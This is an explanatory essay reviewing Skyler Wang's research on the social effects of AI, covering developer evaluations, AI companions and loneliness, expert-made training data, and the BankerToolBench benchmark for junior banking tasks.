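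Anthropic does study such things outside its release tests. Its Societal Impacts team examines effects on people "both individually and collectively", according to the company's *Societal Impacts*. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company was combining this team with its economists and the group that tests its models' limits. One result is close to what Wang and colleagues asked for. It is a study of an organisation, though the organisation carried it out itself. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and staff had begun building tools to keep track of them.

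Other projects still study users as individuals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with people in 159 countries, all of whom already used Claude. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that the wellbeing of about 2,000 users tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Wang and colleagues' description of developers was fair for 2023. It is now too simple for Anthropic's research as a whole, but it still fits much of what the company checks before a release.

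A wider survey suggests they were right about incentives. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Meta, Wang's employer at the time, reported bias tests in detail for its Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. One of the ten people interviewed at developers said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

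Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers disclosed, not how good the tests were, and they left out effects on society because those depend on how people use a model. Their survey does not directly measure what Wang and colleagues want, but it does show that developers often neglect even the simpler checks they could run on their own.

### Effects on other people, and who pays for them

The best recent evidence that tests on users miss something comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Grace Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Of these users, 84.4 per cent used AI mainly for productivity, not company. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising.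 They described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

A rating of ChatGPT's answers would never show this, because better answers give people less reason to ask a colleague. The colleague, who may not use AI at all, loses a conversation too. But Zhao's team found a social effect by questioning individual users, which is evidence against a strict reading of Wang and colleagues. The problem may be less that researchers study individuals than that they ask them only about the product. The statistical evidence on loneliness is modest (p = 0.03 at the end of the two weeks), and the experiment is worth repeating.

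The claim that poor and inexperienced people bear more of the disruption has less support. It is plausible, and the research on non-native speakers fits it, but most of what Wang and colleagues say about inequality in the three cases concerns what may or could happen. Two of the cases centre on a mayor with lawyers and the staff of a giant electronics company, who were hardly short of resources. A few months of news coverage also favours unusual events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on media reports and their own interpretation, and they offer the cases as early signs. They concentrated on harms because they think developers foresee the benefits well enough and tend to play down the harms. This approach can reasonably show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is or who suffers most from it.

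### Who gets consulted, and how quickly

Under a staged release, the lab would still choose which communities to consult and on what terms. Wang and colleagues admit this and call for research on fairer agreements between companies and communities. They add that some marginalised communities may be especially optimistic about technology, which could affect how they judge the risks. The NLLB interviews had a similar weakness, since most of the speakers Meta consulted had emigrated to the United States or Europe.

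Some labs have begun to share a little control over research. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies and the company collected the data. Anthropic concedes that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions". But the outside groups were researchers, not the teachers or office workers who have to live with the results, and the company kept the data.

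Staged release could also miss effects that depend on how many people use a model. Drug trials seldom have this problem, because a patient's reaction to a drug rarely depends on how many other people take it. The trouble with essays began because students everywhere had ChatGPT at once, and a trial at two universities might have missed it. Wang and colleagues note that some effects may appear only at a large scale, which makes the later, long-term studies more important than the staged release. Labs already restrict some models. Anthropic, for example, limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, but it does so to prevent misuse in areas such as biology, not to learn how the model affects the groups it might disrupt most.

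New models come out faster than long-term studies can be completed. For its study of wellbeing, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Between the two surveys, the company published a *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April, another for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and one for Claude Opus 5 in July. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and the study's results came out in December. Wang and colleagues grant that such studies are expensive and that no one can predict every effect. They also want slower releases, which would give researchers more time to study each model. Some findings remain relevant after a model is replaced, because a university that changes how it examines students will not change back when the next version appears.

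### How researchers decide that a pattern is a problem

Wang has also examined the choices hidden in technical work. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), Wang and Samuel Bell, who also worked together on the study of bias in toxic-speech detectors, ask what researchers mean when they call a pattern in their data "spurious". *Big Data & Society* published the final version in 2026. The 2024 preprint is easiest to find under its original title, "The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning", because McGill University's page gives the wrong number for it.

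In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night, for example, rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. Anyone who knew how bright the nights were could still make a fair guess about the tides, so a spurious correlation can be useful. A machine-learning model is trained to find whatever patterns predict the right answer, and infinitely many different rules can fit the same training data. Ordinary training cannot separate the rules that reflect causes from those that don't. Bell and Wang therefore expected researchers to use other standards, and only 12 of the 287 papers they examined relied on causality. They call these other standards "pragmatic frames", and a paper could use more than one.

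*Generalizability* appeared most often, in 126 papers. By this standard, a pattern is bad if it fails on new data, for example when a model that recognises objects in photographs cannot recognise them in sketches. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no rule works on all possible data.

*Relevance* appeared in 104 papers. By this criterion, a pattern is bad if it is unrelated to the task. For example, a widely used image collection includes a photograph of a person holding a fish, labeled "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because the collection has a label for tench but none for anglers.

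Eighty papers used *harmfulness* as the standard. For example, toxicity detectors wrongly flag the word "gay" because so much abuse is aimed at gay people. The correlation between the word and abuse is real and stable, but using it does harm.

Under the criterion of *human-likeness*, used in 53 papers, a pattern is faulty if a person would not use it. For example, image models often identify an animal by the texture of its fur, while people rely more on its shape. The criterion assumes that people everywhere see in the same way, which psychologists have found reason to doubt. It is also hard to reconcile with the ambition to build systems that outperform humans.

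One model for detecting pneumonia had learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays, because its position differed between hospitals. A researcher concerned with relevance might crop the token out of the image, while one concerned with generalizability might test the model at a new hospital. Someone worried about harm would want to know how many sick patients the model had missed. Each could report that the problem was solved without addressing the other two concerns.

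Bell and Wang developed the four frames from 65 papers and then applied them to another 222. They looked for new frames in the second group and found none, but people who start with a list of categories tend to fit what they read into it, so they may have missed some. The frames also overlap, since an irrelevant pattern often fails elsewhere. Published papers also show how researchers justify a decision, which may not be how they reached it.

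The counts matter less than the advice that follows from them, which is to state openly what a model should do and why a given pattern is unwelcome. Bell and Wang point to an earlier proposal that developers should set the hardest tests for a model together with its intended users and others with different interests.

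## AI companions and expert-made training data

McGill University lists Wang's two main current research subjects as how digital platforms shape intimacy and the growing trade in expert-made AI training data. Companies in both areas sell something that used to require another person to be available, such as conversation at night or a specialist's judgement.

### Why people want an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a lasting role in someone's life, such as friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known services. Wang and the communication scholar Marco Dehnert published "On-Demand Intimacy: The Sociotechnical Appeal of AI Companions" in the journal *Social Media + Society* in 2026. On-demand intimacy is their term for the closeness users can get from these products whenever they want it. Sociologists use "sociotechnical" when they think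 a technology's design and the social life around it have to be explained together, so a companion's appeal depends on what else is in the user's life as well as on the software. *The Atlantic* featured the article, according to McGill's *Prof. Skyler Wang's work on AI companionship featured in The Atlantic*.

An AI companion is available when friends are asleep, at work or tired of hearing about the same problem. In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) found that availability and freedom from social judgement first drew Chinese women to "With-you", an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. They interviewed 16 users, analysed content about the companion and recorded their own experiences with it. Tensions followed the initial attraction, so the features that draw people to a companion may not keep them satisfied.

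Wang found that women using Couchsurfing felt indebted to hosts who charged them nothing. Some chatbot users feel a similar debt, although in principle they owe a chatbot nothing and can close the app in the middle of a conversation. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on Replika users who saw their chatbot as a partner with emotional needs and felt obliged to meet them.

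Wang is also studying the growing use of AI in dating apps. In July 2025, McGill announced that he had won an Insight Development Grant from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council for the project. His collaborators are Christopher Dietzel and Stefanie Duguay of Concordia University and David Myles of the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS). The project follows naturally from his work on dating spreadsheets, since an app with AI could take over some of the sorting that people had been doing themselves.

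### Do companions exploit loneliness?

Muldoon and Parke (2025) make a much harsher argument in *Cruel companionship*. They start from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people hold on to a hope that stops them from improving their lives. In "cruel companionship", a user becomes attached to a product that promises intimacy but can't return it, and becomes more dependent on it as a result.

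Muldoon and Parke's explanation is mostly economic. People turn to a companion to feel less lonely, while its developer earns more the longer they stay and the more they reveal. These interests overlap as long as the service helps, but they conflict when a user would be better off leaving, because the company then profits from the loneliness it claims to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They compare the smooth, always-responsive design of companion apps to that of gambling machines, and argue that the apps sell well partly because governments have cut back mental health services and other public forms of care. They also object that many companions are modelled on racial and gender stereotypes of docility and service.

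On-demand intimacy is an idea about what attracts users, and it could be true however the companies behave. Cruel companionship is a claim about how companies make money from that attraction. Muldoon and Parke support it with theory, marketing slogans and other people's studies, saying only that companions "can" exploit "certain users". They accept that the apps may also relieve loneliness. Their argument gives good reason to suspect a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how many users are worse off.

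Some users reject the idea that they have been fooled. In Axios's *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), a woman named Kay said that her AI husband, Jack, is generally agreeable but will disagree with her and tell her no. Trevor, interviewed for Data & Society's *Social Snacks*, thinks of his companion as a "diet" girlfriend and doesn't believe she could replace a human being. Muldoon and Parke's answer is that people can know a companion isn't real and still respond to it emotionally. That may be true, but it makes their claim harder to test, because a user's own account can then hardly count against it.

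Data & Society's researchers share the worry about profit, but they argue that for many users the alternative to an AI companion is isolation. If they are right, comparing these users with people who have plenty of friends will make companions look worse than they are.

### Companionship and well-being

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* is the best available check on both ideas. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters or create their own. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 464,687 messages. The researchers measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. They also asked how intensely people used the chatbots, how much they were willing to reveal, and how many people they were close to offline.

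Only 11.8 per cent of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the service. But 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most, and users sought emotional or social support in 80.3 per cent of the donated sessions. Many people seem to drift into intimacy while looking for entertainment. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of this intimacy is also storytelling, since a romance with a fictional character may be part of a game.

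People who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being overall, but those who named companionship as their main use reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensely or revealed a lot about themselves. The disclosure finding is the most surprising, because opening up to another person usually goes with feeling better. The researchers suspect that part of the reason is that a chatbot can't confide anything real in return and may respond badly to a distressed user.

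People with fewer close ties were more likely to seek companionship, which fits the idea of on-demand intimacy, but the connection was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in who named companionship as their main use. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name it.

The survey recorded everything at one time, so it can't show that companions make people unhappy. Unhappy people may just be more likely to look for a companion and to tell it their troubles. Stanford's own article, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), goes further than the data. It quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, as saying that in many cases people "feel more lonely engaging with AI". The article also links intense use to poor well-being among people with small social networks in particular,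 whereas the paper found no evidence that companionship use weakened or strengthened the connection between a small network and low well-being.

Studies that follow people over time give some support to the more worrying reading. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes an Aalto University-led study covering two years. The study found that the companions offered comfort in the short term, but there was a risk that users would withdraw from important human relationships. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports on another study, in which researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then deepen it. They called their analysis exploratory, and in one version of it heavier chatbot use did not lead to weaker social connection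 later.

Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants. This complicates the charge of exploitation, because few of these users had used AI for company. According to research they cite, only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. Muldoon and Parke deliberately leave general-purpose assistants out of their argument, because the companies behind them have different financial incentives. If such assistants also leave people somewhat lonelier, a product can have this effect without anyone designing it to create attachment. The constant availability of help may be enough, which is closer to Wang and Dehnert's emphasis than to Muldoon and Parke's.

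Researchers would need evidence about companies as well as users to establish exploitation. Zhang and Zhao are trying to identify the features associated with poor well-being, and they have suggested usage limits and referrals to human support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) have developed a way to test such features in randomised trials. They adjust a model's internal workings to increase or reduce relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion or claiming experiences of its own. If a company learned from such a trial that a feature harmed its users, but kept the feature because it held their attention, Muldoon and Parke would have a strong case against that company.

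### Premium labels

Wang also studies the people who teach AI models professional skills. Research on data annotation has mostly dealt with "ghost work", the poorly paid and largely invisible labour of people around the world who do jobs such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. AI developers now also want examples of difficult professional work and people who can judge whether a model has done it well. Handshake grew quickly in this market by recruiting PhD students, graduates and postdocs, according to Sacra's investor-research page *AI Data Labeling Shifts to Experts*.

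*Premium labels* are AI training data made by credentialed experts, whose professional standing gives the data market value. McGill credits the term to Wang. A 2026 American Sociological Association conference abstract sets out the idea, based on a comparison of annotation platforms and interviews with academics and professionals who do this work. The work often pays more than $75 an hour and requires academic credentials.

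The companies present expertise as a guarantee of quality, which lets them charge for a degree or professional reputation. Experts variously describe the work as consulting, service, moonlighting or exploitation. Many try to keep "data work" separate from what they regard as their real profession. Some fear that they are helping to outsource their own field, while others see a chance to influence AI from the inside. High pay, prestige and inside access strongly attract both groups.

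The idea is useful because it separates the value of an expert's knowledge from the value of the expert's name. Suppose a careful graduate student and a famous professor correct a model's chemistry answers equally well. If the professor's corrections sell for more, the buyer is paying for reputation. The interviews and marketing material can show how companies justify the higher price, but not whether the data is better. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model on labels from people with different credentials and compare the results.

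"Cheap Expertise", a study by Robert Wolfe of Rutgers University and Aayushi Dangol of the research organisation foundry10, looks at the same market from the sellers' side. According to Rutgers, they examined posts on X by five data annotation firms and their chief executives, along with 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. They asked what happens to expert careers if AI can copy an expert's abilities at low cost. Dangol calls the future these firms describe "precarious", closer to lower-paid gig work than to a secure profession.

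The two titles can both be right, since an expert's work can be expensive now and cheap later, partly because of the data the expert sold. A radiologist who earns a good fee for correcting a model may be helping to lower the price of radiology. Wolfe and Dangol's evidence for the later fall in price is limited because it comes from chief executives on podcasts, who are also talking to customers and investors and have reasons to exaggerate what their data will achieve. Wang's project has the advantage of including the experts, but their hopes and fears are not evidence of what will happen to their incomes.

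### Turning bankers' judgement into a test

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, released in April 2026, that tests whether AI agents can do the work of junior investment bankers. The paper shows in detail how expert knowledge becomes something a computer can use. Wang and Francisco Guzmán, who had worked together at Meta, are among its 28 authors.

Handshake AI's team worked with 502 current and former bankers, including some from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Evercore. Those who wrote the tasks had at least two years' banking experience and first had to pass an assessment. They produced 100 tasks of the kind a senior banker might give a junior one, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company or preparing slides for a client. An agent receives the request, the relevant files, and tools for looking up market data and company filings. Bankers took an average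 of five hours to complete a task, and up to 21 hours.

For each task, bankers also wrote a *rubric*, a list of things the finished work must get right. The average rubric has 150 items, which an agent either passes or fails. Each item has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. The score for a task is:

Score = 100 × Σ *wᵢpᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of item *i*, and *pᵢ* is 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it fails. Because the score adds up so many items, one serious mistake hardly changes the total. If 150 items had an average weight of 5, failing a critical one would take 10 points off a total of 750, or 1.3 per cent. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that work scoring above 95 may still be unfit for a client, so they also report several stricter measures.

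| Result for GPT-5.4, the best of nine models | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks with an acceptable score on one attempt | 16% |
| Tasks with an acceptable score on all three attempts | 13% |
| Tasks in which the work passed every critical item | 2% |
| Work that bankers rated ready to send unchanged | 0% |

The standard for "acceptable" work was lenient. To set the passing score, bankers rated samples of the agents' work on a five-point scale, and the team chose the score that best matched a rating of 4 or 5, meaning the work needed light edits at most. But bankers had also confirmed that failing any critical item would make the work unacceptable to share with a client. Since only 2 per cent of GPT-5.4's work passed all of those items, most of the 16 per cent deemed acceptable must have failed at least one. A manager could have used these drafts, but only after checking them carefully.

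An AI program does the routine grading, opening the spreadsheets and slides and checking them item by item. Its verdicts matched human grading 88.2 per cent of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 84.6 per cent of the time. Because experienced bankers disagreed about roughly one item in seven, a rubric reflects a negotiated professional standard more than plain facts.

This is an example of a premium label. A banker's sense that a certain mistake would embarrass the firm becomes a rubric line with a weight of 10, which a program can apply thousands of times without consulting the banker again. Lau and colleagues also built the benchmark as a *reinforcement learning environment*, a setting in which a model can practise tasks and learn from its scores, so the rubric that measures how far AI is from replacing a junior banker can also help close that gap. Wolfe worries about a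 world in which "expertise is divorced from the expert", and this benchmark is designed to separate the two.

The scores date from April 2026 and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of the year. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three developers have since released newer ones. By October, *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) described leading agents that could carry work across several days and take over some of the checking and revision that people used to do. Models were already improving quickly in the April results, where GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on 70 per cent of tasks. The method of turning professional judgement into rubrics is likely to matter for longer than the scores.

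### Studying an industry from the inside

Wang studies the market for expert data while working for a company that sells it. The research on premium labels covers the internal features of annotation platforms as well as their advertising, and working in the industry makes it easier to understand how a firm selects experts, divides up their work and decides that a label is good enough. Outsiders like Wolfe and Dangol have to rely much more on what executives choose to discuss in public.

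It also creates risks. Experts who hope for more work from Handshake may be reluctant to criticise the industry to one of the company's researchers. A study that compares platforms may cover his employer's competitors. The term "premium labels" resembles the way companies advertise their product, although Wang uses it to examine that advertising. There is no sign that he has left out uncomfortable views, since the project includes people who consider the work exploitative or a threat to their profession.

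BankerToolBench has a more direct conflict of interest. A company that sells expert data benefits from evidence that AI models still fail at expert work, because the obvious remedy is to buy more expert data. The results may still be right, and other researchers can rerun the test because Handshake AI released the tasks, the code and the grading program. Outsiders will find it harder to check earlier choices, such as which tasks to include and how strictly to define a critical mistake.

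Wang discloses the connection. The benchmark paper lists him under both Handshake AI and McGill, making him its only author with a university affiliation, and his McGill page names both posts. He and his co-authors had also declared their industry ties in their 2024 paper on social-centered AI. But a list of employers doesn't show whether Handshake is one of the platforms in the premium-labels study, helped recruit the interviewees, or can review the findings before publication, which are the details a reader of that research would most need to know.
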